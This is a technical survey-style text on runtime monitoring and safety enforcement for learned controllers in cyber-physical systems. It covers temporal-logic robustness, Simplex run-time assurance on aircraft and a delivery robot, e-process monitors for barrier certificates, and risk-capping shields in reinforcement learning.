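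No algorithm can determine, for every formula, whether raising a parameter τ makes the formula easier or harder to satisfy. Jin and colleagues prove this by taking any formula R(τ) and forming the new formula "τ = 0, or R(τ)". Every trace satisfies the new formula at τ = 0. If raising τ never makes a trace stop satisfying it, then every trace satisfies it at every τ, and so satisfies R at every positive τ. An algorithm that could always determine the direction could therefore determine whether an arbitrary formula holds for all traces, which is undecidable for this logic. For this reason, *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) proves its results on direction only for a subset of formulas.

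A drive that fails one limit also fails every stricter one. An engineer choosing a limit from recorded drives can therefore find the tightest one that a drive meets by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. With two variables, the tightest settings form a trade-off curve. On a simulated car with an automatic transmission, Jin and colleagues found that reaching 100 mph took at least about 12 seconds when the engine could run at up to 4,997 rpm, and about 50 seconds when it had to stay below about 3,280 rpm.

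### What an unfinished trace can settle

A monitor has to act while the car is still driving, so it has access to only the beginning of the trace. In *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, Henzinger and Saraç study monitors that estimate a number from the trace so far and revise it as the trace continues. One of their examples is a server's longest response time, counted in steps. The longest time so far never falls, so it is always a lower bound on the final value, but the average response time can rise or fall, so its current value is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the final average.

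For "always farther than 5 metres", the lowest margin so far can never rise, so a negative value proves that the car has broken the rule, while a positive one proves only that it hasn't broken it yet. For "stopped within 10 seconds", a positive margin before the deadline proves that the car has satisfied the rule, but a negative one doesn't prove a violation, because the car still has time to stop. A monitor that waits for proof of a violation acts too late to prevent it, so engineers set the threshold above zero.

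Memory limits can also bias the estimate. Henzinger and Saraç show that a monitor with a fixed number of internal states can count only up to some maximum, so it may underestimate the longest response time. If the rule allows 10 steps and the monitor can count only to 6, it never detects a violation. A monitor that overestimated the response time would instead cause false alarms.

The lowest margin so far is also a poor guide to what the car should do next. Suppose the car has already come within 1 metre of breaking its rule. One plan would keep a margin of at least 3 metres from now on and another at least 8, but the robustness of the whole trace is 1 under both plans. In *Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic*, Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues (2025) isolate the part of robustness that depends on the future, which they call robustness-to-go. In their simulations,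 robots performed better when they planned with this value than with ordinary robustness.

### After the halt

A chatbot produces no more text once a monitor halts it, but a car keeps moving after a monitor halts the network that controls it. Cutting a trace short preserves a safety property, but this halt ends only the sequence of commands. The distance to a truck ahead keeps changing, so the car can still break a distance limit after the halt.

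In the opening example, the car moves 3 metres per step. If it coasts after the halt, it breaks the 5-metre rule at either threshold. Suppose instead that the fallback brakes, reducing the car's speed by 1 metre per step at each step. If it takes over at 9 metres, the car moves 2 metres, then 1, and stops 6 metres from the truck. If it takes over at 6 metres, the car is 4 metres from the truck one step later. The stricter threshold prevents the violation, but only because the fallback can stop the car in time.

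The necessary margin also depends on speed. At 5 metres per step, the same brakes need another 10 metres, so the fallback must take over while the car is more than 15 metres away. At 3 metres per step, the limit is 8 metres. A fixed distance threshold is therefore either too loose for a fast car or needlessly strict for a slow one.

Stopping is a safe fallback for some machines. The robot arm in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) can lock its joints, but an aircraft in flight has no safe way to stop.

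### Simplex and the recoverable set

The Simplex architecture builds this condition into the monitor. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a system with a high-performance controller (which can be a neural network), a simpler controller that engineers can prove safe, and a decision module that switches between them. The module gives control to the simpler controller when the high-performance controller's proposed action may lead to danger, and switches back once the system is safe and stable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex for learned systems because realistic ones cannot yet be completely verified.

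The network may stay in control only while the system is in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can still keep the rule. For the braking car, a state is a distance and a speed. At 12 metres and a speed of 3, the network may continue because the next state, 9 metres at the same speed, is still recoverable. At 9 metres, the module must switch to the fallback because one more step at that speed would take the car to 6 metres, where it could no longer recover.

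Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a way to compute such a set. They start from a small core of states where the fallback can keep the system forever, such as level flight at a safe altitude. A state belongs to the recoverable set if the fallback, starting there, obeys the rule for T seconds and is in the core at the end. The state's score is

min { margin inside the core after T seconds, lowest margin of the rule during those T seconds }.

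This score is the robustness of "always obey the rule for T seconds, and then be in the core" on the fallback's predicted path. If the score is at least zero, the fallback obeys the rule until it reaches the core and can stay there afterwards. It also stays in the recoverable set on the way, since the rest of its path still leads to the core.

A threshold above zero makes the module switch earlier. If the model is exact and the module checks the next state before each step, this adds interventions without strengthening the guarantee, because a threshold of zero already ensures the rule is kept. An engineer may still want the extra margin in case the model is wrong. Allowing the fallback more time T can only enlarge the recoverable set, so it makes the monitor looser while preserving the guarantee.

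### Run-time assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of supervision run-time assurance and use it with human pilots as well as software. According to Singletary and colleagues, flying into the ground is the leading cause of deaths in F-16 fighter jets, partly because pilots can lose consciousness in hard turns. An automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls the aircraft up.

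That system takes control away from the pilot completely. Singletary and colleagues instead blend the pilot's command with the fallback manoeuvre, giving the fallback more weight as the aircraft approaches the edge of its recoverable set. They tested the method on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The pilot tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and location, and the system enforced them every time.

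Blending the learned controller's commands with the fallback's is gentler than switching between them but harder to verify, because two commands that are each safe can be dangerous when combined. If the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging the two commands sends the vehicle straight at it.

### A delivery robot with a neural network

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) tests Simplex on a wheeled robot meant for parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path. The fallback was a simple controller that steers towards a point a little farther along the path. It had two versions, one running at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5 metres per second.

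The recoverable set was found by dividing the possible combinations of sideways error and heading error into cells. Software then computed bounds on every path the robot could take from each cell under the fallback. A cell counted as recoverable if all those paths stayed within 1 metre and entered a proven core region within 3.5 seconds. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. During driving, the decision module only had to look up the cells that matched the curvature of the path ahead. The lookup took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, well within the robot's 50-millisecond control cycle.

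Jäger and colleagues first simulated 4,000 drives, each with a three-second fault that reversed the steering, using the same equations as in their proof. The module looked ahead by one control cycle, or 0.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. With both versions of the fallback available, the module switched at an average error of 0.44 metres, compared with 0.41 for the slower version alone and 0.39 for the faster. Having both made the recoverable set larger, so the main controller could drift farther before the module had to intervene.

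The physical robot then drove on circular tracks with injected faults. The table adds up the results for three curvatures and three fallback arrangements.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The one-step look-ahead that worked in simulation failed badly on the real robot, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. The proof covers only the modelled robot, so safety on the real one depended on a look-ahead that Jäger and colleagues chose by experiment. All three violations at 0.50 seconds happened when the module used both versions of the fallback and switched directly to the faster one, which had the smaller recoverable set.

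A longer look-ahead isn't provably stricter either. The module checks only the state it predicts at the end of the look-ahead, so it can overlook a path that leaves the recoverable set and returns before then. The module also intervened fewer times with a look-ahead of 0.75 seconds than with 0.50, but the number of injected faults varied between tests, so the totals are not strictly comparable. On the gentlest curve at 0.50 seconds, it intervened 25 to 28 times in each test, with at most 10 faults, so it must have intervened repeatedly during single faults or when there was no fault.

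Finally, a neural network drove the robot around an urban test track, with a look-ahead of 0.60 seconds. Jäger and colleagues had trained it to imitate recordings of a person driving. Over three runs, the module intervened three times, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot never strayed more than 0.41 metres. These figures leave out interventions at the start and end of the track, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities. They report no runs without the monitor, so all three interventions may have been unnecessary to keep the robot within 1 metre.

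They identified one definite false alarm, on a circular track. When the navigation software replanned the path, the estimated curvature jumped and the fallback took over for one control cycle. The module estimates curvature from nearby points on the path. Using more points reduces false alarms caused by noise but can hide a sharp bend and cause misses. They used many points on the physical robot, and this choice affected the balance between false alarms and misses before any threshold was applied.

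### What an intervention costs

A needless intervention can slow a system even when it does no damage. Beirami and Islam (2026) trained a network to control the throttle of a simulated F-16 in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*. A rule required the speed to stay within 5% of a target during the last 10 seconds of a run. Their monitor predicts the next few speeds, with an allowance for error, and picks a throttle setting whose worst predicted case still obeys the rule. If no setting does, it picks the least bad one.

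In ordinary conditions, the network obeyed the rule in all 20 runs without help. When the target speed changed, it settled at the new speed in 2.3 seconds alone and 6.3 seconds with the monitor, so the monitor only added delay here. Under severe disturbances and a tighter rule, the network succeeded in 12 of 20 runs alone and 19 (95%) with the monitor. A simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, which used no prediction, succeeded in 15, and chance could explain the four-run difference between it and the monitor. Beirami and Islam also set the error allowance from undisturbed flights, so the 95% success rate they measured is not guaranteed for disturbed flights.

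Interventions can also cause a mission to fail. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) studies learned drone controllers that a supervisor sometimes overrides to avoid collisions. The override and the return of control can leave the drone in a situation its network handles badly. When a human operator intervened once per flight, a standard network failed about 65% of the missions it would otherwise have completed. Networks designed to cope with interruptions failed 21% to 25%. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes another approach, a variant called Neural Simplex, in which the safe controller passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary switches.

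An override may also do little good if the network has already learned to avoid danger but receives bad data. Zongo and Wei tested two filters on simulated drones whose satellite positions were wrong by up to 60 metres. The first assumed the worst positions consistent with the data and overrode speed commands that looked unsafe. If no command met its safety condition, it used the least bad one, so it had no guaranteed fallback. This filter barely improved safety. The second gave the same worst-case positions to the network and did not override its commands, which reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%.

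A monitor can therefore detect danger well and still be useless if its intervention is poor. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that act on camera images and written instructions. The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks based on standard measures of detection and timing, but in all 15 comparisons, intervening on their alarms produced results no better than never intervening. Changing only the intervention sometimes improved the outcome, though not enough to make the monitor worthwhile. For five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention, the selected threshold produced no alarms on the test data.

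## A monitor that accumulates evidence against a safety certificate

The delivery robot's safety proof did not carry over to the real machine, whose wheels could slip. A monitor can look for this kind of failure by testing whether a proof still fits the way the system actually moves. The monitor in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* does this for barrier certificates, a kind of safety proof. It adds up evidence against the certificate over many steps and raises an alarm when there is enough.

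### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of a system a number, low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. For a system without random disturbances, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires B to be at most 0 in every starting state and above 0 in every unsafe one. From any safe state, the next value of B must be at most λ times the current value, for some fixed λ between 0 and 1. B therefore starts at or below 0 and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

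With random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, B may rise at some steps, and the conditions change:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its current value.

A system that starts at x₀ then stays safe with probability at least 1 − B(x₀). One test system for the monitor is a single number x that must stay between −1 and 1, with B(x) = x². The expected value of x² after the next step is x²(1 − x²)², which is never more than x². A run that starts at x = 0.4 has B = 0.16, so it stays safe with probability at least 84%.

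For more complicated systems, engineers can train a neural network to serve as B. The training penalises increases in B only at sampled states, so the condition on expected changes may fail elsewhere. For another test system, the researchers found a state where the network's value was below 0.127 but the expected next value was above 0.132. A valid certificate can also become invalid later. Lv and colleagues consider obstacles that appear after deployment, in places where B may still be low.

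### From changes in the barrier to a score

The monitor tests the condition on expected changes, under which B should not tend to rise. Before each step, it chooses a bet λ ≥ 0 (unrelated to the constant above) using only what it has observed so far. It then observes the change δ in B and computes the factor 1 + λδ, which is above 1 if B rose and below 1 if B fell. The running score starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by each new factor.

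If the certificate's condition holds, the expected change is zero or negative, so the expected factor is at most 1 whatever the bet. The bet may not exceed 1/B, which keeps the factor from becoming negative because B can fall by at most its current value.

The monitor bets more when recent changes in B have been consistently upward. It divides the sum of past changes by the sum of their squares, giving older changes less weight, and bets nothing if the result is negative. The table applies this rule, with the settings from the experiments, to an invented run in which B starts at 0.01.

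| Step | B after the step | Change | Bet | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | +0.02 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.10 | +0.06 | 25 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.08 | −0.02 | 10 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.20 | +0.12 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.42 | +0.22 | 5 | 2.1 | 21 |

With a threshold of 20, the monitor halts the run at step 6, when B is 0.42, well below the value of 1 it must have in unsafe states.

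### Why a threshold of 20 gives 5%

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes such a score as the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, in this case that the certificate's condition holds. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against it.

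The score is an e-process, meaning that it is never negative and that, if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops. The rule for stopping may use only what has been observed so far. An ordinary significance test with a 5% error rate assumes instead that the analyst fixed the time of the test in advance. A monitor that ran such a test after every step would have many chances to raise a false alarm.

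Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that the score ever reaches a threshold b when the hypothesis is true. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and stop the score when it first reaches b or at step N, whichever comes first. The expected value of the stopped score is at most 1. Let p be the probability that the score reaches b by step N. The stopped score is at least b in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least bp. Therefore bp ≤ 1, and p ≤ 1/b. This holds for every N, so the chance of ever reaching b is also at most 1/b. To limit false alarms to a rate α, the operator sets b = 1/α, which is 20 for a rate of 5%.

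The certificate's own guarantee follows in the same way. If B never rises on average, B divided by its starting value is an e-process. B reaches 1 only if this ratio reaches 1/B(x₀), which happens with probability at most B(x₀).

The false-alarm rate is usually lower than the bound. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (De la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly where the difference comes from. In its example, the score after one step is 4 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.6. At a threshold of 3, the bound is 33% but the true rate is 10%. Crossings account for 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 of the initial unit of money. Another 0.1 comes from overshoot, because the score jumps to 4 when 3 would have been enough. The gambler loses 0.3 on average because the bet is unfavourable, and the last 0.3 remains in runs that did not reach the threshold.

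An operator who knows the distribution of the score can use such a calculation to lower the threshold without exceeding 5%. The barrier monitor is meant for systems whose behaviour is unknown, so its operator cannot do this. But its operator can set the threshold without recorded runs, whereas the conformal methods for language models need a calibration set.

### Stricter thresholds and weaker bounds

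The score measures danger, so a lower threshold is stricter. In the table, the run halts at step 6 with a threshold of 20, at step 5 with a threshold of 10, and at step 3 with a threshold of 5. The bets do not depend on the threshold, so the score follows the same path at every threshold until the run halts. A run that halts at one threshold therefore also halts at any lower threshold, at the same step or earlier.

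Lowering the threshold weakens the guarantee on false alarms. The bound rises from 5% at a threshold of 20 to 10% at a threshold of 10 and 20% at a threshold of 5. At a threshold of 1, the monitor halts every run at the first step, because the score starts at 1 and the first bet is zero.

The monitor can also use a threshold that changes during the run. In the main experiments, the researchers compared three schedules on runs of up to 400 steps. One kept the threshold at 20. A looser one started at about 1,100 and fell to 20, so that brief disturbances early in the run would not trigger an alarm. A stricter one started at about 7 and rose to 20. The looser schedule keeps the 5% bound, while the stricter one raises it to 13.6%.

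No fixed threshold schedule that ever drops below 20 can guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible score. Suppose the threshold is 10 at some step. A score could stay at 1 until then, and at that step jump to 10 with probability 1/10 or fall to 0 otherwise. Its expected value never exceeds 1, yet it causes a false alarm 10% of the time.

### Setting the threshold before the run

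The 5% bound applies if the operator commits to a threshold of 20 before the run. An operator who waits until the score peaks at 12 and then declares 12 to be the threshold cannot claim a false-alarm rate of 1/12, because always picking the peak could raise an alarm in almost every run, even when the certificate is valid. Lowering the threshold during a run invalidates the bound, but raising it is safe because any alarm still requires a score of at least 20.

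Koning's *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value* (2023) uses an ordinary test to illustrate the problem. An analyst claims significance at the 1% level if the data allow it and otherwise uses the 5% level. The test always rejects the hypothesis when the analyst uses the 1% level, so if the hypothesis is true, the error rate in those cases is 100%.

Scores like the monitor's keep a weaker guarantee even if the operator chooses the false-alarm level after seeing the data. Suppose that at each alarm the operator claims a level α no smaller than 1 divided by the current score. If the certificate is valid, the average of 1/α over all runs is at most 1, with runs that have no alarm counted as 0. For example, the operator could claim 5% in 2.5% of runs and 10% in another 5%, because 0.025 × 20 + 0.05 × 10 = 1. But the total false-alarm rate would be 7.5%, so the claim of 5% no longer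 limits how often false alarms occur. The guarantee holds only if α is based on the score at the moment of the halt, not on an earlier peak.

The score restarts at 1 in each run, so the bound applies to each run separately. With a threshold of 20, the monitor could raise an average of five false alarms over 100 runs when the certificate is valid. The operator could set the threshold at 2,000 to limit the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs to 5%, but the monitor would then take longer to detect an invalid certificate.

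### What an alarm means

An alarm is evidence that the certificate's condition fails, which doesn't necessarily mean the system will enter an unsafe state. In one experiment, the researchers disturbed a simulated oscillator from step 100 onward, which made its previously valid certificate invalid. With the looser schedule, the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, but the oscillator never left its safe region. These alarms were correct about the certificate, although halting the runs would have prevented no harm.

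A system can also become unsafe without an alarm. Even a valid certificate allows this with probability up to B(x₀), and a system with an invalid one may fail before the monitor has accumulated enough evidence. In a simulated system whose learned certificate was invalid from the start, 43% of runs became unsafe when the monitor did not intervene. Halting at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so about half of the failures came before any alarm.

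A run without an alarm doesn't show that the certificate is valid, because the run tests the condition only in the states it visits. The run may also be too short to trigger an alarm. In the system with the invalid learned certificate, the score took about 300 steps to reach 20, and runs of 100 steps produced no alarms.

### Tests of the bets

The researchers compared their adaptive bets with a simpler rule that always bets 1/B, which makes the score the current value of B divided by its starting value. They simulated 1,000 runs from each of 1,000 starting states, with the threshold fixed at 20. For the system with B(x) = x², whose certificate is valid, the highest false-alarm rate for any starting state was 4.8% with the simpler rule and 0.9% with adaptive bets. For the undisturbed oscillator, neither rule produced a false alarm.

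Both rules have the same 5% bound, but the adaptive bets detected invalid certificates from far more starting states. For the disturbed oscillator, they produced alarms in more than 5% of runs from 82% of starting states, compared with 18% for the simpler rule. For the system with the invalid learned certificate, the figures were 79% and 24%.

Under the simpler rule, if B starts at 0.1, it must reach 2 before the score reaches 20, even though the certificate only requires a value of 1 in unsafe states. This rule also keeps betting while B falls, which lowers the score before the disturbance begins. The adaptive rule stops betting during a long fall, so it keeps the evidence it has gathered. But from the worst starting state of the disturbed oscillator, the simpler rule detected the problem in every run and the adaptive rule in 92%.

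### A simulated robot arm

The researchers also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack without leaving a box-shaped workspace. The researchers trained one barrier per task on 20 normal runs. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90° or pushing the hand with a constant force, for a total of 180 faulty runs. After an alarm, the arm stopped and locked its joints.

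They set α at 10%, which gives a constant threshold of 10, and tested three schedules on the same starting states.

| Threshold over the run | Runs with an alarm | Runs that left the workspace | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 | 12 |
| Falling from about 550 to 10 | 63 | 65 | 12 |
| Constant at 10 | 131 | 40 | 10 |
| Rising from about 4 to 10 | 137 | 19 | 10 |

Each stricter schedule added alarms and reduced exits from the workspace. The strictest schedule did best, but its bound on false alarms is 27%. That schedule raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs, which are too few to show that false alarms are rare. In many of the remaining exits, the arm left the workspace within two seconds, before the score could reach the threshold.

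Halts can prevent the arm from completing more tasks than the table shows, because most of the faults made the tasks impossible anyway. When the researchers pushed the hand with a force of only 10 newtons, the arm never left the workspace, and it completed 12 of 30 tasks without the monitor. The strictest schedule halted 15 of these runs, and the arm completed 10 tasks.

### Repair after an alarm

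Stopping the arm leaves the task unfinished, so the researchers used the recorded movements to estimate how each fault changed the arm's response and to correct later commands. Under the strictest schedule, the corrected arm completed 101 of the 180 tasks and left the workspace once.

Making the threshold stricter no longer had a consistent effect after this correction. The arm completed 107 tasks with the falling threshold, 112 with the constant one and 101 with the rising one. A stricter threshold ends the recorded runs sooner, which leaves less data for the correction. When the researchers rotated the commands by 137° or 180° in the bowl task, the arm succeeded in 1 of 20 runs with the rising threshold and 16 of 20 with the constant one.

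Lv and colleagues repair the certificate without waiting for statistical evidence. Once sensors detect a new obstacle, their method draws a box around it and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first tries changing only the certificate, then changes the controller as well, and retrains both as a last resort. It checks that the barrier values are compatible wherever the system can enter or leave the box. The repair succeeded for all five new obstacles in the tests and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired controllers earned 16% less reward on average than the originals.

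### Checking the certificate ahead of the system

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) uses proof instead of statistics to check a neural certificate during operation. At each observation, its monitor computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a chosen time, then checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region. The monitor needs the system's equations and the limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller itself.

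The case study uses networks whose units output either zero or a linear function of their inputs. Such a network divides the possible states into cells, and the barrier is linear within each cell. Checking a cell therefore means solving a set of linear inequalities, which a computer can do quickly.

The monitor has to check slightly further ahead than the period it guarantees. Suppose it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and must guarantee the next 5 seconds. It has to check 5.2 seconds ahead, because the check may take up to 0.1 seconds and its result must remain valid until the next result is ready.

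Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one network with eight layers, a verification tool failed to check the whole state space within two hours. The monitor's checks took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average. It found violations in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, 63 with 12 seconds and 164 with 20 seconds.

Looking further ahead makes this monitor stricter because it checks a larger region, which includes any violation in the smaller one. But a larger region also contains more states that the satellite will never visit. A warning means that the certificate fails somewhere in the region, but the satellite may never go there. For another network, whose certificate the verification tool had already found to be invalid, the monitor still passed 142 of the 323 runs even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

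When the lookahead monitor raises no warning, the certificate's conditions hold for the guaranteed period, provided the equations are correct and the checks finish in time. Nothing limits how often it warns about runs that would have stayed safe. The statistical monitor limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that it will detect an invalid certificate. It needs no equations, because it measures how B changes as the system moves. If an unexpected force acts on the system, the lookahead monitor may fail to warn because its equations are outdated, while the statistical monitor can detect the force's effect on B.

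## Shields that cap risk in reinforcement learning

A monitor that has to wait for evidence, like the one on the robot arm, may halt a system too late. A shield is a gate that uses a model of the environment to work out in advance how much danger each action leads to, and stops a dangerous action before it takes effect. Shields are often used in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so the shield has to work before the agent has learned anything.

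### A robot beside a pit

Researchers usually describe the agent's environment as a Markov decision process. This has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a probability that each action leads to each possible next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

Suppose a robot moves on a grid with two rows of four cells. The top row is dry. The bottom row contains the start, two wet cells and the goal, in that order, and a pit runs below the wet cells. The states are the eight cells and the pit. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and any move out of a wet cell has a 10% chance of ending in the pit. Going straight to the goal takes three moves, two of them out of wet cells, so the robot falls with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The detour along the top row takes five moves and has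 no risk.

The lowest achievable risk of a state is the probability of disaster if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. At the start it is 0, because the robot can take the detour. In a wet cell it is 10%, because the robot must make one more risky move to get out. The lowest achievable risk of an action is the probability of disaster if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. Moving right from the first wet cell leads to the second, so its lowest achievable risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19%. If the model is known, a computer can calculate these numbers for every state and action.

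### The classical shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) described what researchers now call the classical shield. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state afterwards, however unlucky it is. On the grid, it stops the robot from moving right out of the start cell or down from the dry cells above the wet ones, because even the safest move out of a wet cell can end in the pit. The robot has to take the detour, where its risk is zero.

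The shield often has to act well before the danger is visible. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and to limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. If it opened at 94 litres and nobody drew any water, the tank could be full before the valve was allowed to close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres.

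Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield by treating the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, an opponent picks any outcome that a rough model of the environment permits, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. A state is winning if the agent can avoid ever losing from there, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows an action exactly when all its possible outcomes are winning states.

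This makes the shield safe, since the agent starts in a winning state, every allowed action leads to a winning state, and no bad state is winning. The agent also never runs out of allowed actions, because a state with none would not be winning.

The shield is also minimally restrictive, because it blocks an action only if the opponent could force a violation afterwards. An environment that fits the rough model could behave like that opponent with some probability above zero, whatever the agent did next, so a shield that allowed the action could no longer rule out a violation. The rule itself must be a safety property, as with the other gates that act on one step at a time.

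Requiring a shield to rule out every violation is often too strict. The classical shield blocks any action that carries a risk of violation, whether that risk is one in a million or 50%, so when every available action carries some risk, it blocks them all.

### A limit relative to the safest action

The rule of Jansen and colleagues, which they call a δ-shield, tolerates some risk. If r(s) is the lowest achievable risk in state s and r(s, x) is that of action x, the shield allows x if

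δ × r(s, x) ≤ r(s).

At δ = 0 it allows everything, and at δ = 1 only the safest actions.

Risks are never negative, so raising δ cannot decrease the left side, and a stricter shield therefore blocks every action that a looser one blocks. This proof requires r to be the same at both settings, which it is because the shield never blocks the safest action, so the agent can still achieve the lowest risk at any δ.

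Jansen and colleagues made the limit relative because in some states every action is dangerous. If the safest action carries a risk of 30%, an absolute limit of 10% would block every action. The relative limit always allows at least one.

A relative limit allows more added risk in dangerous states than in safe ones. At δ = 0.5, if the safest action has a 30% risk, the shield also allows an action with a 60% risk. But if the safest action has no risk, then for any δ above 0 the shield blocks every action that has some. It therefore blocks the shortcut at the start of the grid, as the classical shield does.

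A variant limits the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. Suppose it allows any action that adds at most 10 percentage points to the lowest achievable risk. Stepping into the first wet cell adds 10 points, moving to the second adds 9, and moving from there to the goal adds none. The variant allows all three moves, for a total risk of 19%, because it limits the risk each action adds but not the sum.

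### A stricter shield and a riskier agent

With the δ-shield, a stricter setting can even make an agent fail more often. The following counterexample is new and does not come from any of the papers. An agent starts in state s₀ and has these actions:

| State | Action | Lowest achievable risk | Highest δ that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | a: fails with probability 0.10, otherwise ends safely | 0.10 | 0.50 |
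| s₀ | b: leads to s₁ | 0.05 | 1 |
| s₁ | safe action: fails with probability 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |
| s₁ | c: leads to s₂ | 0.09 | 0.556 |
| s₂ | safe action: fails with probability 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |
| s₂ | d: fails with probability 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.563 |

The agent takes actions a, c and d whenever the shield allows them. At δ = 0.50, it takes a and fails 10% of the time.

At δ = 0.55, the shield blocks a, because 0.55 × 0.10 = 0.055 is more than 0.05, so the agent has to take b. The shield allows c in s₁, because 0.55 × 0.09 = 0.0495 is less than 0.05, and d in s₂, because 0.55 × 0.16 = 0.088 is less than 0.09. The agent now fails 16% of the time. At δ = 1, it can take only b and the safe action in s₁, and it fails 5% of the time.

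In each state, the stricter shield allows no action that the looser one blocks. It still raises the risk because blocking a sends the agent to states it would not otherwise have visited. There, the shield compares each action with the safest one still available, not with the 5% risk that was achievable at the start. Each decision can multiply the lowest achievable risk by up to 1/δ, so after k decisions the total risk can be as high as r(s₀)/δᵏ. Two risky decisions at δ = 0.55 can raise 5% to 16.5%. Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can lead to a violation with high probability.

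Tightening the shield can lower the total risk of the worst policy it allows, and never raises it. At both δ = 0.50 and δ = 0.55, that policy is b, c, d, with a risk of 16%. The agent's policy at δ = 0.50 happened to be safer.

Jansen and colleagues also consider an absolute limit on an action's risk, assuming the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. This caps the total risk but can block too much. In the counterexample, action a carries a 10% risk and action b could lead to a 16% risk. A limit of 9% would block both, although the agent could keep the risk to 5% by taking b and then the safe action.

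### Safe or maximally permissive

A better shield would directly limit the total risk, which is the probability that the agent ever reaches a bad state. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study how good such a shield can be. They call a shield safe if it keeps every agent's total risk within the limit, and maximally permissive if it never interferes with an agent whose total risk is already within the limit. The shield may use the whole history of the run and the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions.

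The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield has both. Their example has five states. From the start state, the agent moves to a left room or a right room with probability 50% each. In either room, a careful action leads to a good end state and a reckless action to a bad one. The limit on total risk is 50%, so the agent may take the reckless action in one room but not in both.

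Suppose an agent is in the left room and proposes the reckless action.

- If the shield blocks it, it also blocks an agent that is reckless on the left and careful on the right. That agent's total risk is 50%, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
- If the shield allows it, it must block the reckless action in the right room, or an agent that is reckless in both rooms would fail every time. But then it interferes with an agent that is careful on the left and reckless on the right, whose total risk is also only 50%.

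The shield cannot choose correctly because it observes only one run, and whether the reckless action on the left is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done on the right. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because every possible run must then be free of risk on its own.

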